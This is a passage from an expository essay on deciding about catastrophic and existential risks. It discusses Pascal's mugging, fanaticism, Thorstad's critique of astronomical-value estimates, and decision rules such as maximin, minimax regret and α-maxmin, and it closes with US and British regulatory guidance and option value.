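The mugger's numbers are invented, but the number of people who could live in the future might be enormous. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom imagines a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom considers this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill similarly estimated that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved, according to a critique of such calculations, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023).

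At the $1.3 million per life that Glennerster and colleagues used, Bostrom's tiny cut in risk would be worth $130 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. The institution in the running example would be worth its $2 billion cost if it lowered the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 6.5 trillion. If only the 8 billion people alive today counted, it would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 5 million.

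A threshold of 1 in 6.5 trillion is too low to be useful, because nobody could rule out that an institution lowers the risk by that much, or that it raises it by that much. Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem by leaving future generations out of their calculation.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every alternative to expected value also has an unattractive feature. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers more trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

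| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like an excellent deal, but someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond:

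- Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, the view that any sure gain is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough gain. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.
- Refuse one of the trades. This is timidity, which means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slightly lower probability.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

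The same problem arises for losses. A government that was fanatical about losses would accept a guaranteed catastrophe to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. A timid government would sometimes refuse to exchange a risk of catastrophe for a slightly higher risk of a far smaller one. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses even harder to accept than timidity about gains.

### Ways to avoid fanaticism

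Pascal could refuse the mugger if there were a limit to how good an outcome can be. If happy days stop adding value after the first quadrillion, the mugger's best offer has an expected value of only a tenth of a happy day. Anyone who maximises expected value can avoid fanaticism only by setting such a limit.

The drawback is that improvements near the limit count for almost nothing. Suppose that 10 billion extra years of happy life would bring total value very close to the limit, and that someone has to choose between two coin tosses. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With the limit, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra happy years. The value of helping people on Earth could also depend on how much happiness there had been in distant galaxies,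 because that happiness might already have brought the universe close to the limit. And if the limit is high enough, Pascal should still hand his wallet to a mugger who offers a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. The answer then depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. A 0.1% risk of nuclear war consists of thousands of different possible wars, each much less likely. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 is also about 1 in 1,000 over a century, so whether a government ignores it could depend on the period it considers.

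Beckstead and Thomas describe a better way to ignore very small probabilities. It ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share of the probability (the threshold) at each end, except to break ties. But if the chance of saving 10^80 lives is just below the threshold, it counts for less than a chance just above the threshold of saving one life. The rule also still allows long shots. If the threshold is 0.001%, any sure gain is worse than a 0.0011% chance of a large enough one. And the rule could exclude the catastrophes that matter most. In the model used by Glennerster and colleagues, the worst pandemics have a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,800, so a threshold of 0.1% would remove at least a third of the expected deaths.

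Ordinary risk aversion does not avoid fanaticism either. Suppose someone values saving *N* lives at the square root of *N*. If the probability falls by a factor of a million, the number of lives must rise by a factor of a trillion to compensate, but some number is always large enough. Risk aversion solves the problem only if it is strong enough to put a limit on utility, which has the drawbacks described above. Risk aversion makes the problem worse for losses, as the dismal theorem illustrates. A government could avoid fanaticism about losses by changing its attitude to risk only if it became extremely willing to gamble when facing the worst disasters.

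### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, thinks these drawbacks are too serious and that we should accept fanaticism, even if we reject expected value. One argument in the paper uses two principles. According to stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. According to separability, events on a distant planet that we can't affect should make no difference to our choice.

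Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives a simple version, illustrated here with small numbers. Suppose we can either create one happy life for certain or take a 10% chance of creating 11. A distant planet will have no happy lives if our gamble would win. If the gamble would lose, the planet will have between 1 and 10, with each number equally likely.

| Happy lives on both planets | Probability if we choose the sure thing | Probability if we gamble |
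|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Gambling is better by stochastic dominance, because it only moves one percentage point of probability from the worst total to the best. By separability, it is also better if we ignore the distant planet. The same reasoning works for any probability, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating slightly more than a trillion happy lives is better than creating one happy life for certain.

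Fanaticism also has problems. Suppose a fanatic plays a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so whatever she wins, she would pay $100 to exchange it for another game. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 beforehand to stop herself from making the exchange, although she could have kept her prize for free by refusing the exchange. In games like this, stochastic dominance also contradicts the most general form of separability. Kosonen notes that the two principles are consistent if separability applies only when our risks are independent of the distant ones, and that this weaker version still supports fanaticism.

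Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that plausible moderate views avoid some of the arguments for fanaticism, and that fanatics also face the difficulties raised by the remaining arguments. Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that reasonable people can have a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but that the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite are irrational. Because philosophers are so divided, a government has good reason to prefer a case for spending that works on either view.

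### What surviving one century is worth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, David Thorstad (2022) accepts expected value for the sake of argument but questions how much a small cut in risk achieves. Suppose every century of human existence is worth *v* and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in each.

1. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*. Adding up the value of each century, weighted by the chance of surviving it, gives an expected future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.
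2. If humanity survives this century, it gains this century's *v* and then has the same expected future ahead of it. Surviving is therefore worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*.
3. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*.
4. The value of removing that risk is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. A 20% risk makes the cut larger in percentage points, but it also makes humanity likely to die out soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. Bostrom's calculation ignores the risks in later centuries. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving another billion years, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million.

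If a century amounts to 10 billion lives, removing a tenth of its extinction risk still saves a billion lives in expectation. In a later paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that reducing the risk may still be valuable, but perhaps not astronomically so.

Thorstad's 2023 critique shows how much this can change a cost estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biotechnology by 1%. One of their models put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the programme also works only in the present century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. Rich countries pay similar amounts for a year of healthy life, so their governments might still approve such a programme, but a donor could save a year of life for about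 $100 through the best global health charities.

### High risk now and low risk later

The most important reply is that the risk of extinction may not stay constant. Many people who worry about it think we live in a "time of perils", when technology has become dangerous but we haven't yet learned to manage it. If humanity survives this period, the risk may fall to a low level and stay there.

Suppose the risk is 20% in each of two perilous centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it by 2 percentage points. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, so its chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. A safe future is worth about 10,000 centuries, so the cut is worth about 160 centuries instead of a tenth of one. Thorstad's results show that this value falls quickly in other cases.

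| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and so soon. If the risk is high because technology is powerful, it could rise as technology advances. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that this model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the greatest risks probably come from new technology. He also objects that the model assumes societies spend the right amount on safety. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but Toby Ord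 puts the risk from natural causes over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks.

Someone could accept most of these doubts and still calculate a large value for a cut. If the 160-century case has a 1% chance of being right, and the cut is otherwise worth a tenth of a century, the cut's expected value is about 1.7 centuries. But the more the argument relies on a small chance of an immense future, the more it resembles the mugger's.

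### Effects that nobody can foresee

The effects of a policy continue long after anyone can predict them, and the unforeseeable effects may be far larger than the foreseen ones. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman raised this problem as an objection to judging actions by their consequences. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

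One reply is that such effects cancel out. As far as the bandit could tell, killing the woman was as likely as sparing her to lead to a future tyrant, so the possibility makes no difference to expected value. In 2016, Greaves accepted this reply for such cases but argued that it fails when there are strong reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no clear way to weigh them. Research on deflecting asteroids may be an example, because it could be misused.

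Even a slight imbalance between the unforeseen effects could be decisive. Suppose the institution in the running example lowers the yearly risk by 0.01 percentage points in foreseeable ways, but its unforeseen effects will either raise or lower the risk by 0.05 points. If both are equally likely, the expected reduction is still 0.01 points. If the unforeseen effects are 60% likely to raise the risk, the expected reduction is zero.

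Cluelessness is not a reason to do nothing, because the distant effects of doing nothing are just as hard to predict. People who work on extinction risk also reply that preventing extinction has a large and fairly predictable long-run effect, the existence of future people. Whether that is good depends on how their lives go, which is also uncertain. The objection is weaker against a government that only wants to protect people now alive, because such a government can rely mostly on effects over the next few decades.

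### Governments, small states and donors

The probabilities in the running example are far larger than those in Pascal's mugging. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to 9.5% over a century, and the institution would lower this to 8.6%, which gives it about a 1-in-110 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Regulators routinely act on much smaller risks to individuals, such as a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. But removing that risk for 100 million people will almost certainly save about 1,000 lives, whereas the institution will most likely prevent nothing. One argument for using expected value is that it works best because gains and losses average out in the long run, and this argument is therefore weaker for catastrophes.

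The probabilities are much smaller for individual contributors. A small state that pays 0.1% of the institution's budget, or $2 million a year, reduces the yearly risk by 1 in 10 million if its effect is proportional. If the state ignores probabilities below one in a million, it will refuse to pay. A thousand such states would all refuse, although together they could reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000. Kosonen's thesis discusses conflicts like this as "each-we dilemmas" and considers whether contributors should judge their effect as a group.

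A single $5,000 donation reduces the risk by about 1 in 4 billion, again assuming a proportional effect. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the same money could save one life from malaria. Which use of the money is better depends on how much the catastrophe would destroy.

| Lives lost in the catastrophe | Expected lives saved by $5,000 |
|---|---|
| 7 million, as in the running example | 0.002 |
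| Everyone alive today | 2 |
| Everyone, plus future generations at a constant risk | about 26 |
| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives | 2.5 million |

The donor should choose malaria prevention in the first case and the institution in the others, if the institution is as effective as assumed. If it were a tenth as effective, the benefit to people alive today would no longer be enough to justify choosing it, and the choice would depend on how the donor values future generations. A rich country's government normally pays millions of dollars to save a life at home, so for it the institution passes the test even at seven million deaths.

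The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on these risks to voting, where people accept a small chance of making a difference without thinking they have been tricked. The comparison works well for a small state that joins an institution with a known effect, but less well when that effect is a guess.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer on the grounds that an everyday action has a minuscule but realistic chance of affecting humanity's future. But we have no reason to think that buying the pint would make extinction less likely rather than more likely. A donor to an asteroid survey may have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference, but can at least check how many asteroids the survey finds and whether anyone could deflect them.

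## Decision rules for when probabilities are disputed

Officials who disagree about a probability can still agree on a policy if all their estimates are on the same side of the break-even value, which is a yearly risk of 0.02% for the institution in the running example. But because there is so little historical data, one official may trust a model that puts the risk at 0.001% a year while another trusts one that puts it at 1%. To average the two estimates, they would have to agree on how much credence each model deserves, and they may disagree about that at least as much as about the risk itself. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that either don't use these credences or use them differently.

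### Three options and two models

Suppose the officials can do nothing, fund the institution for $2 billion a year and cut the risk by a tenth, or join a treaty whose restrictions cost $300 billion a year and cut the risk by half. The catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. Each figure below is the option's annual cost plus the expected annual loss from the catastrophe, in billions of dollars.

| Option | If the yearly risk is 0.001% | If the yearly risk is 1% |
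|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1,000 |
| Institution | 2.9 | 902 |
| Treaty | 300.5 | 800 |

Doing nothing is best if the low-risk model is right, and the treaty is best if the high-risk model is right. The institution is never the best option, but it is the choice under several of these rules:

- **Expected value** weights each column by the credence in that model.
- **Maximin** compares the options by their worst figures, here all in the right-hand column.
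- **Minimax regret** compares each option with the best one under the same model. The difference is the regret, and officials choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the risk is 1%, for example, the institution's regret is 902 − 800 = 102.
- **α-maxmin** takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best figures. The worst gets a weight of α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1 that expresses pessimism, and the best gets 1 − α.

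| Rule | Do nothing | Institution | Treaty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 1% credence in the high-risk model | 11.0 | 11.9 | 305.5 | Do nothing |
| Expected value, 5% credence | 51.0 | 47.9 | 325.5 | Institution |
| Maximin (worst figure) | 1,000 | 902 | 800 | Treaty |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 200 | 102 | 299.5 | Institution |
| α-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 500.5 | 452.5 | 550.3 | Institution |
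| α-maxmin, α = 0.8 | 800.2 | 722.2 | 700.1 | Treaty |

Under expected value, the institution is the best choice when credence in the high-risk model is between about 2% and 74%, and the treaty is best above that range. Officials whose credences all fall within the range would choose the institution, so they need much less agreement about the models than it first seems.

One old rule is to treat every possibility as equally likely when nobody knows the probabilities. With two models, this also leads to choosing the institution. But if researchers had published three versions of the high-risk model and one of the low-risk model, the rule would give the high risk 75% of the weight and narrowly favor the treaty. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, calls the rule arbitrary because, by assumption, nobody has any reason to think the possibilities are equally likely.

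### What maximin requires

If officials apply maximin to outcomes instead of expected losses, they won't pay for either the institution or the treaty. The worst outcome under every option is that the catastrophe happens, and the total cost is then $100 trillion if they did nothing, $100.002 trillion with the institution and $100.3 trillion with the treaty. They would also reject any other spending that only lowers the probability of the catastrophe. They would pay for a $2 billion food reserve that reduced the loss itself by a tenth, because the worst outcome would then cost about $90 trillion.

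The version in the table compares each option's worst expected loss across the models, which makes more sense for institutions that prevent disasters. But the result depends heavily on which models the officials include. If the highest estimate were 0.5% instead of 1%, the worst expected losses would be 500, 452 and 550, and the officials would choose the institution. They would choose the treaty only if the highest estimate were above about 0.75%. An official who wants the treaty therefore only needs to get one model with a high enough estimate included.

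The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it in a theory of justice and thought it suited only special situations. In Sunstein's summary, these are situations in which people have no reliable probabilities, care very little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and have other options that could lead to results they can hardly accept.

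Economists, including John Harsanyi, objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. The table illustrates their objection. Even if everyone gave the high-risk model a credence of one in a million, people following maximin would still join the treaty, although joining would have an expected cost $299.5 billion a year higher than doing nothing.

Sunstein replies that the objection assumes people have a credence. If they can't assign probabilities, their choice of maximin doesn't show that they are ignoring small ones. He concedes that a version of the objection could work when officials know that the probability is within some range of small values. This concession matters here because officials do know something about the range for many of these dangers. For example, few people would put the yearly risk of nuclear war at 50%.

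Some economists argue that people always have probabilities. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. For instance, an official who chooses the institution by expected value must give the high-risk model a credence between 2% and 74%. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Being able to infer these probabilities doesn't mean that the dogs, or people, have good evidence for them.

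### Sunstein's conditions

*Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) describes the maximin rule as generally a terrible idea for regulation, because it would probably make people worse off, but lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may justify removing the worst case, in one because it is fairly likely and in the other because it is extremely bad. The third involves a probability distribution with a fat tail. In the fourth, officials can't assign probabilities at all, and only this situation clearly calls for a rule other than expected value. *Averting Catastrophe* (Sunstein 2021) argues that maximin may be necessary in that situation if the worst case is disastrous enough.

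According to the 2024 article, maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains from the two are not hugely different, and following the rule does not itself cause very large losses. Officials can often judge whether these conditions hold without probabilities, as long as they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. Sunstein calls this a crude form of cost-benefit analysis. By the same reasoning, if two options have similar worst cases and one has a far better best case, officials should choose that one.

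These conditions support choosing the institution over doing nothing, because it costs $1.9 billion a year more if the risk is low but saves $98 billion if the risk is high. They give much less support to choosing the treaty over the institution, because the treaty saves another $102 billion if the risk is high but costs an extra $297.6 billion if the risk is low. Someone could still choose the treaty because they think the high-risk model is probably right, but that choice would depend on a judgment about probability.

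Following maximin for every danger could also exhaust the budget. Twenty treaties, each covering a separate danger and costing $300 billion a year, would together cost $6 trillion a year, or more than 5% of world output. Sunstein imagines a society that spends everything on potential catastrophes of unknown probability and has nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely. Martin and Pindyck raise a similar concern using a model of several catastrophes, although it assumes known probabilities.

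### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that a lack of proof is no reason to put off protection against a serious danger. It has many versions, some of which hardly anyone would dispute. In the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's more demanding version, society should take precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold. Gardiner added that the danger must be realistic, so people need not guard against dangers that are merely imaginable. This requires some judgement about probability, even if only that it isn't negligible.

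Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good candidates for maximin. Sunstein points out that the crops now look like a poor example, as does nuclear power, which the political theorist Jon Elster had used to defend the rule. He also doubts that climate change meets the condition of caring little about gains, because eliminating the worst case would make energy far more expensive and probably increase poverty.

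Critics also make the more basic objection that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, because each carries some risk. Banning modified crops might prevent an ecological disaster, but it could also deprive very poor people of cheap food. A world AI authority might prevent a catastrophe, or a dictator might take control of it. If a government must avoid any action that could contribute to a disaster, and doing nothing counts as an action, then the principle forbids both creating the authority and not creating it.

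The charge is right about a principle in that form, but it fails against a rule that compares options, because one option always comes out at least as well as the others. Comparing worst outcomes is still useless if human extinction is the worst outcome of every option. Officials then need to know how likely extinction is under each option, which is the probability they couldn't agree on.

A milder version avoids most of these problems. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) describes three versions that Sunstein has proposed for catastrophic harms. Under the weakest, regulators simply consider catastrophes even when they are very unlikely. Under a stricter one, they add a margin of safety, whose size depends on its cost, much as people buy insurance. Under the strictest, they select the worst case and try to eliminate it. In the running example, the $2 billion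 institution would be a natural margin of safety, while the treaty would be harder to defend as one.

### How minimax regret depends on the list of options

Minimax regret appeals to a government that expects criticism later. Whichever model is right, the institution is at most $102 billion a year worse than the best available choice. Doing nothing could be $200 billion a year worse, and the treaty almost $300 billion worse.

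The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose someone proposes a complete moratorium on the dangerous activity, which would cost $500 billion a year and remove 95% of the risk. Its total loss would be about $500 billion under the low-risk model and $550 billion under the high-risk one. The lowest possible loss under the high-risk model is now $550 billion instead of $800 billion, so every other option's regret under that model rises by $250 billion.

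| Option | Largest regret without the moratorium | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 450 |
| Institution | 102 | 352 |
| Treaty | 299.5 | 299.5 |
| Moratorium | – | 499 |

The officials would now choose the treaty, although neither the treaty nor the institution has changed. This would be a serious defect in a negotiation, because a delegation could shift the result by making an extreme proposal that it knows everyone will reject. Expected value, maximin and α-maxmin avoid this problem because they score each option independently of the others.

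### Aversion to unknown odds

A classic experiment shows that people dislike unknown probabilities, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. One urn contains equal numbers of red and blue balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. This preference is inconsistent with maximizing expected value. If they avoid the second urn when betting on red because they think it is less than half red, they should prefer it when betting on blue.

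Farber thinks this attitude may be irrational in a laboratory but reasonable in government. When two models of the same danger give completely different results, we probably don't understand the danger, and both models could be wrong. Something could happen that neither model considers. This is a fair point, but it supports caution only if surprises are more likely to be bad than good, or if bad ones matter more.

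The smooth ambiguity model, developed by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, puts this aversion into a formula. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the expected utility of an option under each model.
2. Pass each result through a function that gives extra weight to bad results. How sharply the function curves represents how much the decision maker dislikes not knowing which model is right.
3. Average the results, using the credence in each model.

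Squaring the losses in the first table is a simple way to give large ones extra weight. With a 1% credence in the high-risk model, doing nothing scores 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 1,000², or about 10,001, the institution about 8,144, and the treaty about 95,797. Lower scores are better, so the institution is the best choice, whereas doing nothing has the lowest expected loss at the same credence. Squaring also lowers the credence at which the treaty becomes the best choice, from about 74% to about 34%.

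The model is flexible, and it gives the same result as expected value if its curve is replaced with a straight line. But using it still requires a credence for each of the possible models, and the officials couldn't agree on those credences. Farber thinks it fits cases where we know all the possible models and how they behave, and are unsure only which is correct.

### Farber's case for α-maxmin

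Farber prefers α-maxmin as a practical tool because an official has to answer only three questions: what is the best case plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing them? The calculation is simple arithmetic, and politicians, journalists and the public can all understand the questions. Elected or appointed officials then make the value judgement openly, rather than experts making it through their choice of technical assumptions.

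α-maxmin also improves on maximin by taking account of the gains people could miss. Suppose a new technology could bring gains worth $2 trillion a year or losses of $1 trillion, and banning it would bring neither. Officials using maximin would ban it, but those using α-maxmin would allow it if α were below two-thirds. When the best case is only that nothing bad happens, as with an asteroid, there is much less to weigh against the worst case.

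However, α-maxmin only partly avoids the dispute about probabilities. In the example, the high-risk model is the worst case for all three options, so α-maxmin gives the same result as expected value with a credence of α in that model. An official who can't decide whether to give the high-risk model a credence of 1% or 5% must still decide whether α should be 0.01 or 0.05, and that choice again determines whether to pay for the institution. The advantage of α-maxmin is that people can discuss α as an attitude to risk without having to agree about the evidence.

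The two rules can select different options when there are more than two models. Suppose a third model puts the yearly risk at 0.1%, as in the original example, so that doing nothing loses 100, the institution 92 and the treaty 350. Someone who gives 1% credence to the highest estimate and splits the rest equally between the other two would choose the institution by expected value. But with α at 0.01, α-maxmin still selects doing nothing because it uses only the lowest and highest estimates, even though the middle one might have the best evidence. Farber mentions a variant that also gives weight to the expected value of the better-understood middle cases, which solves this problem but requires probabilities for those cases.

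The rule works well when it gives the same result for a wide range of attitudes. Here, everyone whose α is between about 0.02 and 0.74 would choose the institution. The range could be much narrower if the institution were compared with something slightly cheaper or more expensive.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, starts with the policies instead of the probabilities. It looks for a policy that performs acceptably across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. In Farber's account, it works roughly as follows:

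1. Analysts list several candidate policies, along with the uncertain inputs and a plausible range for each.
2. A computer model calculates how each policy performs in every combination of inputs. There may be a few hundred cases or several hundred thousand.
3. Analysts identify the policies that do well in many of these futures.
4. They search the results for the conditions under which those policies fail.
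5. They redesign the policies to deal with these weaknesses and run the model again. Decision makers then see which weaknesses remain.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, with RAND's help, used this method in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. Analysts simulated the river and its reservoirs under thousands of combinations of future flow and demand, then looked for what the bad futures had in common. Lake Mead, the main reservoir, was in danger mostly when the river's flow averaged less than about 18.5 cubic kilometres a year over the long run and less than 16 during an eight-year drought. The analysts then tested packages of measures such as conservation, water reuse and desalination. Some measures appeared in every package, so planners could start with those without first agreeing on how dry the climate would become.

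A small version for the running example might use yearly risks of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, losses of $10 trillion, $100 trillion and $1,000 trillion, and an institution that removes 1%, 10% or 50% of the risk. At $2 billion a year, the institution's expected benefit exceeds its cost in 18 of the 36 combinations, including 3 of the 12 where it removes 1% of the risk and 9 of the 12 where it removes 50%.

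An analyst might then evaluate a smaller institution that costs $400 million and removes half as much risk as the original in each case. It is more robust, repaying its cost in 24 of the 36 combinations, but its net benefit is lower when the danger is serious. Under the running example's original assumptions, the smaller institution has a net benefit of $4.6 billion a year instead of $8 billion.

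The 24 out of 36 is not a probability. If the analyst had included more low-risk models, the institution would have failed more often, and nothing in the method determines how many to include. Robust decision making is therefore better for finding out what a policy's success depends on than for deciding whether to adopt it. The method also needs a model that can simulate the danger. Engineers understand rivers and reservoirs fairly well, but a computer model of how states would respond to an AI crisis would consist largely of guesses, and running it a hundred thousand times wouldn't make those guesses more accurate.

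The choice of scenarios matters so much that Farber wants agencies to standardise them where they can. Climate researchers already share one set of scenarios for how societies might develop and another for greenhouse gas concentrations, so different teams can compare their results. Most of the other dangers in this field have no comparable shared set.

### Official guidance in the United States and Britain

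Under Circular A-4, the 2003 guidance for US regulators from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), officials can present several plausible scenarios when scientific uncertainty is too great to estimate probabilities. They should include any information that helps show which scenario is most likely, and consider doing more research before they make a rule. Farber objects that the circular contains no advice on how to build the scenarios or what to do with them. An official could publish the first table in this section and do no further analysis.

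Farber proposed filling this gap by adapting the federal rules for environmental impact statements and adding references to techniques such as α-maxmin and robust decision making. Many agencies and courts are already familiar with how those federal rules treat uncertainty.

OMB (2023) revised its circular in November 2023. The biggest change to its treatment of uncertainty was to drop the presumption of risk neutrality, under which a 1% chance of losing $100,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000. Officials could instead use a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure loss that a person would consider equally bad. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), the final text showed how to calculate it with a relative risk aversion of 1.4. With that value, a 1% chance of losing 90% of one's consumption is as bad as a sure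 loss of 3.7%, about four times the expected loss of 0.9%.

Some critics thought accounting for risk aversion was impractical, and others argued that regulation covers large populations, where gains and losses average out. OMB agreed that officials could often ignore risk aversion when a rule has only modest effects on each person, but not when losses are large and concentrated. It also distinguished accounting for risk aversion, which maximises people's welfare, from the precautionary principle, which it took to mean more caution than maximising welfare would require.

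The revision would have helped with only part of the problem, because agencies still need a probability to calculate a certainty equivalent. LawAI, a legal research institute, had asked OMB to make clear that agencies should count even very unlikely catastrophes as important effects.

The revised Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules from January 2025. That same month, an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to restore the 2003 text. American officials therefore have roughly the same advice on disputed probabilities as they had two decades ago. Cordes, who reviewed the draft revision for OMB, writes in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that the restored version is still useful but out of date in several respects.

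In the 2022 edition of its Green Book, the British Treasury asks officials to test how their results change with their assumptions and to calculate switching values, the points at which a different option becomes the best. In the example, these are yearly risks of 0.02%, above which the institution is better than doing nothing, and about 0.75%, above which the treaty is better than the institution. This is break-even analysis with more than two options. Officials then need to agree only on which side of each switching value the risk lies, but if their estimates fall on both sides of one, they still need another rule.

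Agencies can also respond to uncertainty by leaving a number out. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air, arguing that its figures had conveyed too much certainty. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the agency still planned to quantify the reductions in emissions, and that the Clean Air Act doesn't make its standards depend on a comparison of costs and benefits. In an earlier case discussed in Farber's *Uncertainty* (2011), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because nobody could quantify the risk. If officials in the example did the same, they would leave out the expected losses from the catastrophe and compare only the costs of $0, $2 billion and $300 billion.

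## Building now or waiting for better information

Officials who disagree about which model of a danger to trust can wait for better evidence before deciding whether to build an institution to guard against it. Waiting avoids spending money on an institution that turns out to be unnecessary, but it leaves people unprotected in the meantime.

### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Economists developed the idea for decisions about land, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions, such as building this road, too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

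Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to a piece of land that a government can develop now or later. Suppose that preserving it will be worth $10 million in the later period, and that development will be worth either $30 million or nothing, with equal probability. A government that has to decide in advance would choose development, which is worth $15 million on average. A government that can wait for the answer will get $30 million half the time and $10 million the other half, or $20 million on average. The option value is the difference:

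E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]) = 20 − 15 = $5 million

Developing the land today therefore makes sense only if it brings in at least $5 million more in the first period than preserving it would. Option value doesn't depend on risk aversion and is never negative, but it is zero if nobody will learn anything or if nothing they could learn would change the decision.

McDonald and Siegel found that the option to wait can be so valuable that it is best to delay a project until its benefits are twice its cost.

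### Irreversible costs and irreversible harm

Option value can favor waiting, because a government can't get back what it spends on laboratories, training and negotiations, but it can also favor founding institutions early, because a catastrophe that happens in the meantime can't be undone. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how these two kinds of irreversibility pull in opposite directions.

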